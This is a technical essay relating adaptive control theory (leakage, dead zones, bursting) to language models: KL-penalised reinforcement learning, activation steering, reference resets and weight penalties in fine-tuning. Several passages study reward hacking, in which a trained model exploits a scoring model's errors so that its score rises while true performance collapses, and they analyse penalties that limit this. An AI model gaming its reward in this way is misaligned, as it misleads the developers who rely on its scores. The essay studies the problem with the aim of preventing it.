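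## Which parts of the control theory should apply to language models?

The control results so far concern controllers that adjust a few parameters while they run, but a language model's weights usually stay fixed during use. Whether a result could apply depends on what the correction acts on and whether that quantity keeps its value from one step to the next. Parameter drift requires a quantity that does, because drift is the sum of many small changes. Leakage-induced bursting requires one too, because a pull can only undo learning that the system has retained.

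### Four corrections compared

| Part of an adaptive controller | KL-penalised reinforcement learning | Penalty on weights | Activation steering | Reminders in context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted parameter | Weights | Weights | None | None, but the text grows |
| Task signal | Reward for sampled responses | Training loss on examples | None while the model runs | User messages, tool results |
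| Disturbance | Sampling noise, errors in the scoring model | Noise from small batches, wrong labels | Text that shifts the activations | Conflicting or distracting text, random choice of tokens |
| Excitation | Variety of prompts and responses | Variety of examples | No counterpart | No clear counterpart |
| Pull | Slope of the KL penalty | Slope of the squared distance between weights | Added vector, or a push back into a range | Restated goal |
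| Reference | Output probabilities of the reference policy | Zero or earlier weights | Target level or normal range of activity | Original goal |
| Memory | In the weights | In the weights | Only through the context | In the context |

A language model's weights are the adapted parameters during training and part of the plant during use. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a running model as a plant whose weights determine how its state evolves from token to token, with prompts and other interventions as the control inputs. The theory of leakage should therefore apply mainly to training. For a running model, the simpler theory of feedback, with its offsets, delays and overshoot, is the better guide.

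### Training with a penalty

Annaswamy and Fradkov treat a correction term in the adaptation law as equivalent to a penalty on the parameters' squared norm. This equivalence, already noted for leakage and ℓ2 regularisation, is exact when the pull has a constant coefficient and the parameters are updated by plain gradient descent. For e-modification, the penalty's weight would have to change with the error.

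Gaudio and colleagues also compare projection to projected gradient descent, which returns the parameters to the nearest allowed point after each step. They compare the dead zone to early stopping, but this match is looser because a dead zone lets adaptation resume when the error grows, whereas early stopping normally ends training for good once the loss on validation data starts to rise.

The KL penalty corresponds to an unusual kind of leakage. Let $\Delta$ be the change in the weights since training began at the reference policy. For small changes,

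$$\mathrm{KL} \approx \tfrac12\,\Delta^{\mathsf T} F \Delta,$$

where the Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how strongly each combination of weights affects the output probabilities on the training prompts. The pull on the weights is then about $-\beta F\Delta$. It is strong along combinations that change the outputs and zero along those that do not. Hovd and Bitmead's directional leakage does nearly the opposite, since it acts only where the data give no information. The KL penalty therefore opposes changes that the task needs, but leaves the weights free to drift in directions that have no effect on the training prompts.

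Success can reduce excitation in reinforcement learning, as it does in a controller. Suppose training scores each response relative to the average for the same prompt. If all responses to a prompt earn the same reward, the reward term vanishes for that prompt and the KL penalty acts alone. The model might then lose some of what it has learned, until wrong responses reappear and learning resumes. However, many reinforcement learning methods deliberately add randomness to encourage exploration, as Gaudio and colleagues note, while a controller tries to follow its target closely.

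*On the Periodic Behavior of Neural Network Training with Batch Normalization* (Lobacheva, Kodryan and colleagues, 2021) reports a related cycle in image classifiers trained with weight decay, which pulls the weights toward zero, and batch normalisation, which rescales signals inside the network. Because of the rescaling, multiplying the affected weights by a constant leaves the outputs unchanged but changes how much difference each update makes.

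Early in a cycle, large gradients make the weights grow. Once the network fits its data almost perfectly, the gradients become small and the decay shrinks the weights, which increases the effective step size. Halving the weights quadruples it. Eventually the steps become so large that the network leaves the good solution. The loss jumps, the weights grow again, and a new cycle begins.

In one run, with a learning rate of 0.01 and a weight decay of 0.001, the jump came around epoch 200 (an epoch is one pass through the training data). The decay alone would halve the weights in about 177 epochs. When Lobacheva and colleagues fixed the norm of the weights at epoch 150, the jump did not occur, and when they fixed it at epoch 180, the loss rose once and then stayed low. They also found the cycle in more conventional training setups.

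As in Hsu and Costa's bursts, the pull acts almost unopposed while errors are small. However, the decay damages the solution only indirectly. The outputs do not depend on the size of the weights, but shrinking the weights raises the gain until learning overshoots. Fine-tuning may end long before that happens. For example, with a learning rate of 0.00001 and a decay of 0.1, 10,000 steps would shrink the weights by only about 1%.

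### Running a model with fixed weights

Steering a model with fixed weights is closer to a constant push on an actuator than to leakage. Suppose the heated room's controller has learned to halve every deviation each minute, and someone adds a heater that contributes an extra half degree per minute. The temperature settles one degree too high, even if the room was already at the right temperature. If someone removes the heater, the extra degree fades within minutes, because no parameter has stored the heater's effect.

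Constant steering, as *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) defines it, is a push of this kind. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), which concerns models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, calls such interventions open-loop because their strength does not change in response to what happens next.

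Nguyen, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller*, instead treat the network's layers as successive moments in time. The error is the difference between the average activations for two sets of prompts, one with the wanted behaviour and one without. This makes steering a proportional controller. Its correction is a fixed multiple of the error, so a lasting disturbance leaves a steady-state offset. To counter the offset, they add a term that sums the errors over the layers.

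The two readings are compatible. Researchers compute the averages in advance from example prompts, so simple vector addition applies the same push to a new prompt whatever the current activations are. The sum runs over layers, not tokens, so it does not accumulate during a response. Directional ablation, which Nguyen and colleagues also cover, responds to the current activations. It removes all activity along a chosen direction, so it is a corrective pull toward zero with a gain of 1.

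The context can carry memory even when the weights are fixed, because tokens that a model produces under steering become part of the text from which it predicts later ones. *Closing the Loop* (2026) reports an effect of this kind in a model that generates music. Steering moved the pitch away from its starting level for 96 tokens, then held it there with declining strength for another 64. Over the last 192 tokens, after steering stopped, the pitch recovered by only 36% in one test and 40% in the other. This partial recovery is consistent with memory in the generated notes, but the test songs had extreme pitches, so the model may have had little tendency to return to them anyway.

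For reminders, the context is the main store of memory. Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *Drift No More?*, treat the conversation history as the changing state of a model with fixed weights. They measure the KL divergence $D_t$ at turn $t$ between the model's predictions and those of a stronger model, which stands in for behaviour consistent with the user's goal. Their equation is

$$D_{t+1} = D_t + g_t(D_t) + \eta_t - \delta_t,$$

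where $g_t$ is the systematic change, $\eta_t$ is bounded noise and $\delta_t$ is the effect of a reminder. Any restoring force is in $g_t$, which describes the model's own behaviour. The reminders come at fixed turns, whatever the size of $D_t$, so they are scheduled pushes and not corrective pulls in the strict sense.

Dongre and colleagues present the equation as a way to interpret their results, not as a full description of language models. It is also unclear how much $D_t$ depends on its earlier values. In their fits without reminders, the slope of the change in $D_t$ against $D_t$ was between about −1.0 and −1.4, and the slope would be about −1 if successive readings were unrelated.

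### What does not carry over

Stability proofs for adaptive controllers usually require the unknown parameters to enter the error linearly. In the scalar plant, this allowed the terms containing the parameter error to cancel in the rate of change of $V$. Annaswamy and Fradkov explain what goes wrong otherwise. Suppose the plant contains an unknown function $f(\theta)$, the controller uses $f(\hat\theta)$ to cancel it, and the error obeys $\dot e = -ke + f(\theta) - f(\hat\theta)$. With a gradient update of $\hat\theta$, the quantity $V = \tfrac12 e^2 + \tfrac12(\hat\theta-\theta)^2$ changes at the rate

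$$\dot V = -ke^2 + e\,\big[f(\theta) - f(\hat\theta) + (\hat\theta - \theta)\,f'(\hat\theta)\big].$$

The bracket is zero if $f$ is linear, but equals $(\hat\theta-\theta)^2$ if $f(\theta) = \theta^2$. In the quadratic case, with $k = 1$, $e = 0.1$ and a parameter error of 1, $V$ rises at a rate of 0.09, so $V$ no longer proves that the system stays under control. Many neural-network controllers avoid this problem by adapting only the outer layer, where the weights enter linearly. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that very few solutions also cover the inner layers, which fine-tuning a language model usually changes.

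The guarantees also assume that the designer knows some facts about the plant, such as the sign of the input's effect. Nobody has a comparable description of a language model. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models inside control systems, argues that classical control tools transfer directly to such systems. Yet it names bounding the model's errors, and analysing stability from that bound, as the field's main open challenge. Without such a bound, a designer cannot choose a dead zone that comes with a guarantee. Even within adaptive control, *Implicit Regularization and Momentum Algorithms in Nonlinearly Parameterized Adaptive Control and Prediction* (2019) warns that naively adding regularisation penalties affects stability and performance.

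An adaptive controller usually has a measurable error that should be zero. Reinforcement learning has a reward, but nobody knows the highest reward that a language model could earn with good answers, so nobody can tell when the remaining error is small. Methods that rely on this error, such as e-modification and the dead zone, therefore need a substitute for it. A model that performs many tasks also has many errors, and a correction that reduces one may increase another.

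Controllers in this theory keep adapting during use, whereas language model training normally ends before release. If performance collapses during training, the developer can return to an earlier checkpoint, so a burst may waste computation without harming any user. Fixed weights cannot drift during use, but they also cannot adjust to new conditions.

Annaswamy and Fradkov's second link to machine learning concerns such a change in conditions. In it, engineers train a neural-network controller until it works well, and the plant then changes without their knowledge. Annaswamy and Fradkov expect the closed loop to be highly prone to bursting, and leave its analysis as an open problem. They describe the burst as involving both the weights and the plant's state, which suggests that the weights are still adapting. With fixed weights, the change could cause a large error, but the controller could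 not end it by relearning.

### Four hypotheses

The control theory suggests four expectations for language models. They are hypotheses, because the proofs behind them do not cover such models.

The farther a pull's reference is from the best setting for the task, the more the pull should reduce task performance. In the earlier example with constant curvature, doubling that distance quadruples the reduction. A test has to measure the distance and the reduction separately. To measure the distance, researchers could train a model without the pull and record how far it has moved when its performance on held-out tasks peaks. They should measure the reduction by task performance rather than by the reward, which includes the scoring model's errors.

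Pulls that act only outside a set range should harm task performance less than constant pulls, if ordinary work stays within the range. This is how switching σ avoided the offset in the scalar plant. A fair comparison requires both pulls to prevent the same amount of unwanted behaviour, because weakening a pull also tends to reduce the harm it does to performance. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* is consistent with this hypothesis, as it attributes failures of constant steering to a strength that does not adapt as the environment changes. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* proposes a strength that fades during the response. That strength depends on time, not on the model's state, so its success would not confirm the hypothesis.

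A pull that acts only in directions the task does not use, as in directional leakage, should reduce task performance least. Researchers would have to estimate these directions from sample prompts, and a direction that one task does not use may matter for another, so a good test would include tasks that were not used to choose the directions. Such a pull may also protect against fewer kinds of error. A consistent scoring error pushes the weights in directions that the training data strongly determine, and the pull does not act in those directions.

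Oscillation should require memory, delay or excessive gain. Constant steering with fixed weights should therefore shift a model's behaviour without making it oscillate, unless the context carries the effect forward. If the behaviour does oscillate, researchers can replace the earlier steered text with unsteered text and run the model again. If the oscillation then stops, memory in the context is the likely cause. In training, a cycle of forgetting and relearning should appear only in runs long enough for the pull to undo what the model has learned. A pull that removes 0.1% of the learned change per step needs about 690 steps to halve it, so a 100-step test could miss the cycle.

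## What does a penalty for leaving the reference policy cost in reinforcement learning?

How much reward a KL penalty gives up on a prompt depends on how often the reference policy already answered that prompt well.

### Where the penalty lets training settle

Training maximises $\mathbb{E}[r] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. For a single prompt, this means choosing a probability $\pi(y)$ for every possible response $y$, on condition that the probabilities add up to 1. The derivation in *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) handles that condition with a Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$:

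$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y) - \beta\sum_y \pi(y)\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + \lambda\Big(\sum_y \pi(y) - 1\Big).$$

At the optimum, the derivative with respect to each $\pi(y)$ is zero:

$$r(y) - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi(y)$ gives

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}.$$

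The optimal policy multiplies each response's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by the sum of these products, $Z$, so that the probabilities add up to 1. *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists call this form the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution. The objective's maximum is $\beta\log Z$.

The optimal policy depends sharply on $\beta$. For example, suppose the correct answer earns a reward of 1 and all others earn 0. If the reference policy gives the correct answer 1% of the time, the optimal policy gives it 2.7% of the time at $\beta = 1$, 7% at $\beta = 0.5$, 60% at $\beta = 0.2$ and 99.6% at $\beta = 0.1$.

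The optimum is below 100% because the last increases in probability add more to the penalty than to the reward. At $\beta = 0.2$, giving the correct answer 60% of the time yields an average reward of 0.60 and a penalty of 0.42, for a net of 0.18. Giving it every time would yield a reward of 1 and a penalty of 0.92, for a net of only 0.08.

The same calculation for other reference probabilities gives these chances of a correct answer:

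| Reference probability | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 0.5$ | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 73% | 88% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 10% | 23% | 45% | 94% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 7% | 60% | 99.6% |
| 0.01% | 0.03% | 0.07% | 1.5% | 69% |

The penalty prevents the largest share of the possible improvement on prompts that the reference policy rarely answered correctly. At $\beta = 0.2$, the share lost is about 1% if the reference policy answered correctly 50% of the time, 40% if it did so 1% of the time, and over 98% if it did so 0.01% of the time. By contrast, in the quadratic balance between learning and a constant pull, the share lost did not depend on the distance to the reference.

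### What the penalty protects against

Some of the reward lost to the penalty may not be a real loss, because training can exploit a scoring model's errors. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) show a run in which a small model was trained on school mathematics and graded by a larger model. Although the larger model had access to the correct answers, the small model learned to exploit the larger model's errors, and the true reward collapsed.

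Suppose the scoring model in the example makes such an error and gives 1.5 to a bad response that the reference policy produces once in a million attempts. The correct answer still earns 1 and has a reference probability of 1%.

| $\beta$ | Correct answer | Exploiting response | Other responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7% | almost 0 | 97% |
| 0.2 | 60% | 0.07% | 40% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 1.5% | 0.4% |
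| 0.05 | 31% | 69% | almost 0 |
| 0.02 | almost 0 | almost 100% | almost 0 |

Lowering $\beta$ from 0.2 to 0.1 makes the model much better, but lowering it further to 0.05 makes it much worse, even though its average score still rises. The penalty can suppress the exploiting response only because the reference policy produced it ten thousand times less often than the correct answer. If the two had been equally common, the exploiting response would be more likely than the correct answer at every $\beta$.

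The penalty should also counter a collapse of diversity, in which a model gives nearly the same response every time. Maximizing average reward does not discourage this, because a model that always repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that gives many different correct answers. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) traces the collapse to this objective and argues that a KL penalty can only counteract it, and needs careful tuning to do so.

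The penalty's guarantee is weak. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum keeps a nonzero probability for every response the reference policy could give, but that probability may be tiny. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and have rewards of 1 and 0.9, the optimum gives the better one 2.7 times as often as the other at $\beta = 0.1$, and about 22,000 times as often at $\beta = 0.01$.

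At any $\beta$, the optimal policy keeps the reference policy's probability ratio between two responses with equal rewards, so a correct method that was a hundred times rarer than another stays a hundred times rarer. For reasons like this, *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (2026) concludes that this optimal policy often concentrates on a few responses when the penalty is weak and all correct answers earn the same reward.

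Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note that after training on checkable answers, models often do better on a single attempt but solve fewer problems than before when given many attempts, and they may also lose earlier skills.

### Why several teams dropped the penalty

A checkable reward removes much of the first danger because training has no scoring model to exploit. Instead, a program can compare a mathematical answer with the known solution or run code against tests. A checker can still distort training, for instance by rewarding the required format separately from the answer, but its errors are fewer and easier to find.

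According to Ackermann and colleagues, the KL penalty slows training and may not improve the result, so the developers of the GLM-4.5 and Olmo models left it out for rule-based rewards. DAPO, a widely used training method for reasoning models, also omits it. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) give two reasons for omitting the penalty: the model can explore more freely, and training needs less memory without a second model to store.

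In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) directly compared different penalties by training three models on mathematics, with the original model as the reference. The table shows the percentage of single attempts that were correct at the end of training. AIME and HMMT are hard competitions for school students, and MATH-500 is an easier set of problems.

| Test | Model | Before training | $\beta = 0.01$ | $\beta = 0.0001$ | No penalty |
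|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | Qwen3-4B | 29.5 | 36.9 | 45.3 | 40.9 |
| AIME 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 27.6 | 29.3 | 35.8 | 32.2 |
| HMMT 2025 | Qwen3-4B | 9.4 | 12.1 | 16.0 | 16.6 |
| MATH-500 | Qwen2.5-3B | 58.3 | 64.0 | 66.9 | 66.9 |
| MATH-500 | Llama-3.2-3B | 38.2 | 49.0 | 50.9 | 51.5 |

Compared with $\beta = 0.0001$, the stronger penalty eliminated about half of the gain on AIME 2024 and most of it on AIME 2025. On MATH-500, it eliminated a third of the gain for Qwen2.5-3B and 15% for Llama-3.2-3B. This pattern matches the formula's prediction of larger losses on harder tests, but the harder tests also involved a different model and different training problems. The weak penalty's lead over no penalty on AIME is less certain because each year's AIME has only 30 problems, so one problem is worth 3.3 points.

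Diversity did not collapse in this experiment. On AIME 2024, the share of problems that Qwen3-4B solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 45.6% to 66.7% without a penalty and to 71.1% with the weak penalty.

The formula alone does not account for the loss at $\beta = 0.01$. At that value, the optimal policy's odds of a correct answer are $e^{100}$ times the reference policy's, so it would be correct practically every time unless the reference policy had almost no chance of success. Training evidently stopped well before this optimum or could not reach it.

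One likely reason is that real training changes much more than the chance of a correct answer. In the ideal case, raising that chance from 1% to 100% requires a KL divergence of only 4.6. But if the model also changes its style and diverges from the reference policy by an average of 0.05 per token, the total over a 2,000-token response is 100. At $\beta = 0.01$, the penalty is then 1, which equals the reward for a correct answer.

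The penalty may not account for everything the model failed to learn. Mittal and colleagues sampled eight responses per prompt. If the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time, only about 8% of these groups of eight contain a correct response at first, and the model can't learn what works from the rest.

### Moving the reference policy during training

In *Scaling Up RL* (2025), a team at NVIDIA kept a small penalty ($\beta = 0.0001$) and moved the reference policy. The team trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 136,000 problems in mathematics, code, science, logic puzzles and instruction following, using about 16,000 GPU hours.

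The team defends the penalty by arguing that its starting model could already reason coherently, whereas arguments for dropping the penalty often concern models without such preparation. When the team trained without the penalty, the entropy of the model's outputs, a measure of their variety, fell sharply early on and stayed low. A penalty of 0.0001 reduced the fall, as did two other remedies.

As training went on, however, the KL term came to dominate the loss and the updates shrank. The KL term's share of the loss needs careful interpretation, because the training method scores each response relative to the others for the same prompt, and the scores in a group cancel out on average. The reward part of the loss can therefore be near zero while still driving large updates.

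When scores on a validation set (problems held back from training) fell or stopped rising, the team did a hard reset, replacing the reference policy with a recent copy of the model and clearing the optimiser's memory of earlier gradients. Training ran in eight stages, with a reset before the second and two more during the sixth and seventh. Extending the first stage without a reset had caused a sharp drop on programming problems, and the first reset allowed improvement to continue.

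The final model beat its starting point by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. These gains reflect the whole training recipe, because the team also changed the data, the rewards and the number of sampled responses between stages. Even the recovery after a reset may be partly due to clearing the optimiser.

The formula for the optimum makes clear what resets do to the penalty. If each round of training reaches its optimum and then becomes the reference for the next, the factors multiply:

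$$\pi_m \propto \pi_{m-1}\,e^{r/\beta} \propto \pi_0\,e^{m r/\beta}.$$

*Potential emergence in LLM agents* (2026) shows that $m$ such rounds are equivalent to one round against the original reference with a penalty of $\beta/m$. With $\beta = 0.5$, a correct answer that starts at 1% probability reaches 7% after one round, then 36%, 80%, 97% and 99.6% after the next four.

Resetting the reference therefore removes the penalty's protection along with the loss in task performance. In the earlier example with a faulty scoring model, five rounds at $\beta = 0.5$ would give the correct answer 98% of the time, but ten rounds would give the exploiting response 69% of the time. The same problem occurs in control engineering, where a reference value that follows the estimate can no longer stop it from drifting.

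Real rounds end before reaching the optimum, and the path training takes may matter. Ackermann and colleagues found that reference resets led to regions where the reward was more accurate, and improved results on a summarisation task. They attribute this to resets favouring flat optima, where small changes to the weights barely affect the reward. Exploits often depend on a narrow quirk of the scoring model, which makes their optima sharp. Ackermann and colleagues then penalised the size of the reward's gradient directly, without a KL penalty, and got better results than with the KL penalty.

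### Stability without gains

Training without a penalty can reduce test accuracy even when the rewards are checkable. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter mathematics model using DAPO. The training reward kept rising, but accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked at about 37% after 140 steps and then fell. Both training and testing checked final answers, so a faulty scoring model did not cause the decline. The mathematics model was learning patterns that worked on the training problems but failed on others.

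Huang and colleagues went back to the best checkpoint, made it the reference policy, and resumed training with different penalties.

| $\beta$ | Accuracy on AIME 2024 after the restart |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fell at once |
| 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1 | Improved briefly, then collapsed |
| 1 | Stayed stable but did not improve |

Performance deteriorated rapidly when the pull was toward the original model instead of the best checkpoint. This fits the expectation that a pull hurts performance more when its reference is further from a good setting.

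The stagnation at $\beta = 1$ is worse than the formula implies. For a training problem that the reference policy solved 37% of the time, the optimal policy at $\beta = 1$ would succeed about 61% of the time. The strong penalty therefore seems to have suppressed the exploration needed to find better solutions, as well as lowering the level at which training would settle.

Huang and colleagues attribute the collapse under weaker penalties to the direction of the KL divergence. Because it averages over the trained model's responses, responses that the model has stopped producing barely affect it. Suppose the reference policy uses two solution methods equally often, and the trained model uses the second only once in 1,000 attempts. The divergence is then 0.69, so the penalty is 0.07 at $\beta = 0.1$. The divergence in the opposite direction, averaged over the reference policy's responses, is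 2.8 and keeps growing as the second method becomes rarer. In their measurements, a larger $\beta$ greatly reduced the first divergence but had much less effect on the second.

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* disputes part of this explanation, arguing that the penalty's strength and the rewards also matter, and that changing the direction of the divergence does not by itself prevent concentration.

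ARMOR replaces the penalty with correct examples from the reference policy, including one in each group of 16 responses, so the model continues to train on solutions it might otherwise stop producing. It also computes updates for a mixture of the trained model and the reference policy, which permits larger steps where the reference policy assigned a high probability.

With ARMOR, the model's accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 37.1% to 43.0%, and a second model, Qwen3-8B-Base, improved from 37.0% to 48.1%. Huang and colleagues used AIME 2024 to choose the best checkpoints, so the smaller gains on AIME 2025 are safer evidence. On that test, the first model rose from 15.2% to 18.1% and Qwen3-8B-Base from 28.1% to 34.5%. Generating the extra responses increased the computation needed for sampling by about a quarter.

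The ARMOR experiments also tested resetting the reference. Updating it every 80, 120 or 160 steps gave a higher peak than never updating it. With Qwen3-8B-Base, updating it at every step brought fast early gains but late instability, presumably because such a reference no longer constrains the policy. Updating it at every step for the first 110 or 180 steps and then freezing it kept the early gains and the stability. These tests concern ARMOR's reference responses and mixture, so they are only indirect evidence about resetting the reference in a KL penalty.

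### When the gradient does not match the penalty

Some of the measured cost comes from the way programs implement the penalty. A program cannot add up the KL divergence over every possible response, so it estimates the divergence from responses the model has just generated. Let $\rho$ be the reference policy's probability for a generated token divided by the trained model's. Shah and colleagues compared two common estimates:

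$$\mathrm{K1} = -\log\rho, \qquad \mathrm{K3} = \rho - 1 - \log\rho.$$

Both have the correct average. But training uses the gradient of the penalty, and a change in the weights affects that average in two ways. It changes the estimate for a given response, and it changes how often the model generates that response:

$$\nabla\,\mathbb{E}[\hat K] = \mathbb{E}[\nabla \hat K] + \mathbb{E}\big[\hat K\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big],$$

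where $\hat K$ is the estimate for the whole response. A program that adds the estimate to the loss captures only the first term. A program that subtracts it from the reward captures only the second.

| Implementation | Gradient | Result in training |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero on average | Often unstable |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
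| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable, but weaker than K1 in the reward |

Putting the K1 penalty in the loss adds noise but, on average, doesn't pull the model toward the reference. Raising the probability of one token lowers the probabilities of the others, and these changes cancel out when weighted by how often the model generates each token.

GRPO, a popular training method, uses K3 in the loss. The gradient of this term corresponds to that of a KL divergence in the opposite direction at each token, so it pushes the model to cover the tokens that the reference policy would choose. A single token can also make K3 very large. If the trained model generates a token to which it gave a probability of 0.001 and the reference policy gave 0.5, K1 is about −6 and K3 is about 493.

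Shah and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics for 250 steps with $\beta = 0.05$. K1 in the reward beat K3 in the loss by 6.2% in relative terms on mathematics tests, and by 19.1% on college physics, chemistry and biology. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the advantage was larger on mathematics (15.9%) than on the sciences (3.7%). A developer who used K3 in the loss could therefore blame the penalty itself for worse performance caused by a biased gradient. It is still unclear why the correct gradient does better, since neither output variety nor distance from the reference policy accounted for the difference.

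Even with correct gradients, a larger $\beta$ reduced performance, and in a test on code reasoning with $\beta = 0.1$, training without any penalty worked best. Bias also does not explain the collapse that Huang and colleagues observed, because they saw the same pattern when they repeated their experiment with an estimator that gives correct gradients.

The penalty was more useful when the model learned from old responses. Large training runs often save time by generating responses with a copy of the model that is several updates behind. Shah and colleagues tested this with copies 5, 10 and 20 updates old and a $\beta$ of 0.005. Training was unstable without a penalty, but using K1 in the reward or K3 in the loss stabilized it. A fair estimate of the penalty's effect on performance in such a run has to include the progress that would have been lost to instability without it.

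Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*, combined a corrected KL objective with regular updates of the reference policy and a limit on the weight given to old responses. They report scores up to 6 percentage points higher than DAPO's on AIME. This result shows that a penalty need not prevent strong performance, though it does not show which of the three changes helped.

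### Corrections only where an answer fails

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner*, replaced the fixed pull with one that depends on the quality of each response. The reference model receives the question and the trained model's response, with instructions to copy the response if it is correct and otherwise repair it with as few changes as possible. Training makes the repaired version more likely only if it gets a higher reward than the original.

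This resembles the control methods that switch off a pull inside a safe range. Here, the safe range is the set of responses that the reference model cannot improve, even if it would have written something very different. As the trained model gets better, the reference model improves its responses less often, so the correction weakens even though its coefficient stays the same. In the coding experiment, the share of improved responses eventually fell below 10%.

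Ma and colleagues first compared three ways of training a three-billion-parameter model on dialogue and programming. With a KL penalty, both the reward and the divergence from the reference policy levelled off early. Without any constraint, the reward rose and then collapsed. With the refiner, both the reward and the divergence kept rising.

They designed the comparison to expose the weakness of a fixed penalty. They raised the learning rate until training with the KL penalty began to collapse, adjusted the penalty to restore stability, and then ran the refiner version with the same settings. The results show that a fixed penalty can hold back training under these conditions, but they don't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

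Ma and colleagues next trained a coding model with 1.5 billion parameters. Its average score on four benchmarks was 25.2% before training, 29.3% with DAPO and 33.0% with the refiner. The refiner's average was about 13% higher than DAPO's in relative terms. The 30.8% gain they emphasise is relative to the model before training.

The DAPO baseline may have been weaker than usual, because the settings for its run include a KL coefficient of 0.01 and DAPO normally has no KL penalty. The refiner also supplies corrected solutions to learn from, which DAPO does not have, so part of the refiner's advantage may come from this additional teaching and not from a lighter constraint. The refiner lengthened training by 48%, from 17.8 to 26.3 hours.

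### Does the penalty make training oscillate?

In a controller, leakage can cause a cycle of forgetting and relearning, and a correction based on old measurements can overshoot. The NVIDIA team, Huang and colleagues, Shah and colleagues, and Ma and colleagues all describe unstable training. They report plateaus, sudden drops, spikes in the KL divergence, and collapses from which the model did not recover without intervention, but none reports a regular oscillation of the reward or the divergence, with or without reference resets.

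DAPO's prompt filter may make the cycle less likely. It discards prompts whose sampled responses are all right or all wrong, so a mastered prompt adds no pull. The runs by NVIDIA and by Huang and colleagues both used this filter.

A narrow reference policy can make the pull too strong. *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) analyses policies that choose a continuous action, such as a movement, from a bell-shaped distribution. If the reference distribution has standard deviation $s$ and its mean differs from the policy's by $\delta$, the slope of the penalty is $\delta/s^2$. A reference ten times narrower therefore pulls a hundred times harder, which can destabilise training even where the reference is a poor guide.

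All four teams used fixed values of $\beta$, so their results don't show how well rules that adjust it during training would work. NVIDIA ran the closest test, using a bonus for varied outputs that switched on and off to hold the entropy near a target. The bonus reduced the loss of variety but required careful calibration.

A rule that raises $\beta$ whenever the divergence exceeds a target, and lowers it otherwise, can overshoot. The divergence responds only after many updates, and by then the rule may have raised $\beta$ too far. A developer could check for this by plotting both quantities. If the rule is overshooting, each peak in the divergence would come before a peak in $\beta$, and adjusting $\beta$ more slowly should make the swings smaller.

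## What happens when fine-tuning pulls the weights toward their old values?

A developer can pull a model's weights toward their old values during fine-tuning, usually supervised fine-tuning, to add a new skill without losing old ones. This differs from a KL penalty, which penalises changes in the model's outputs. Without such a measure, a network that learns a new task often loses earlier skills abruptly, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. How much the pull reduces performance on the new task depends largely on whether that task requires changing the weights that the old skills rely on.

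### Three penalties

Let $w_i$ be one weight and $w_i^0$ its value before fine-tuning. Three common penalties, each added to the training loss, are

$$\underbrace{\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i w_i^2}_{\text{weight decay}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum_i (w_i - w_i^0)^2}_{L^2\text{-SP}} \qquad \underbrace{\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(w_i - w_i^0)^2}_{\text{elastic weight consolidation}}$$

Weight decay pulls weights toward zero. Suppose a weight starts at 0.8 and the new examples contain no information about it. Weight decay slowly moves it to zero and erases its contribution, whereas $L^2$-SP leaves it at 0.8. Fine-tuning is often too short for this to matter, which may be why *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) reports that changing the weight decay had a minimal and noisy effect on the loss.

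Li, Grandvalet and Davoine (2018), in *Explicit Inductive Bias for Transfer Learning with Convolutional Networks*, proposed $L^2$-SP (SP stands for "starting point") as the standard penalty for fine-tuning image classifiers. They trained networks on a large image collection, fine-tuned them on a smaller one, and tested them on both. The table gives accuracy on the new task, with the change in accuracy on the old task in brackets.

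| New task | Weight decay | $L^2$-SP | Importance-weighted pull |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor scenes | 79.6% (−24.1) | 84.2% (−5.3) | 84.0% (−4.9) |
| Dog breeds | 81.4% (−14.1) | 85.1% (−4.7) | 85.1% (−4.2) |
| Objects, 30 images per class | 81.5% (−15.4) | 83.5% (−4.2) | 83.3% (−3.6) |
| Objects, 60 images per class | 85.3% (−16.9) | 86.4% (−3.6) | 86.0% (−3.2) |

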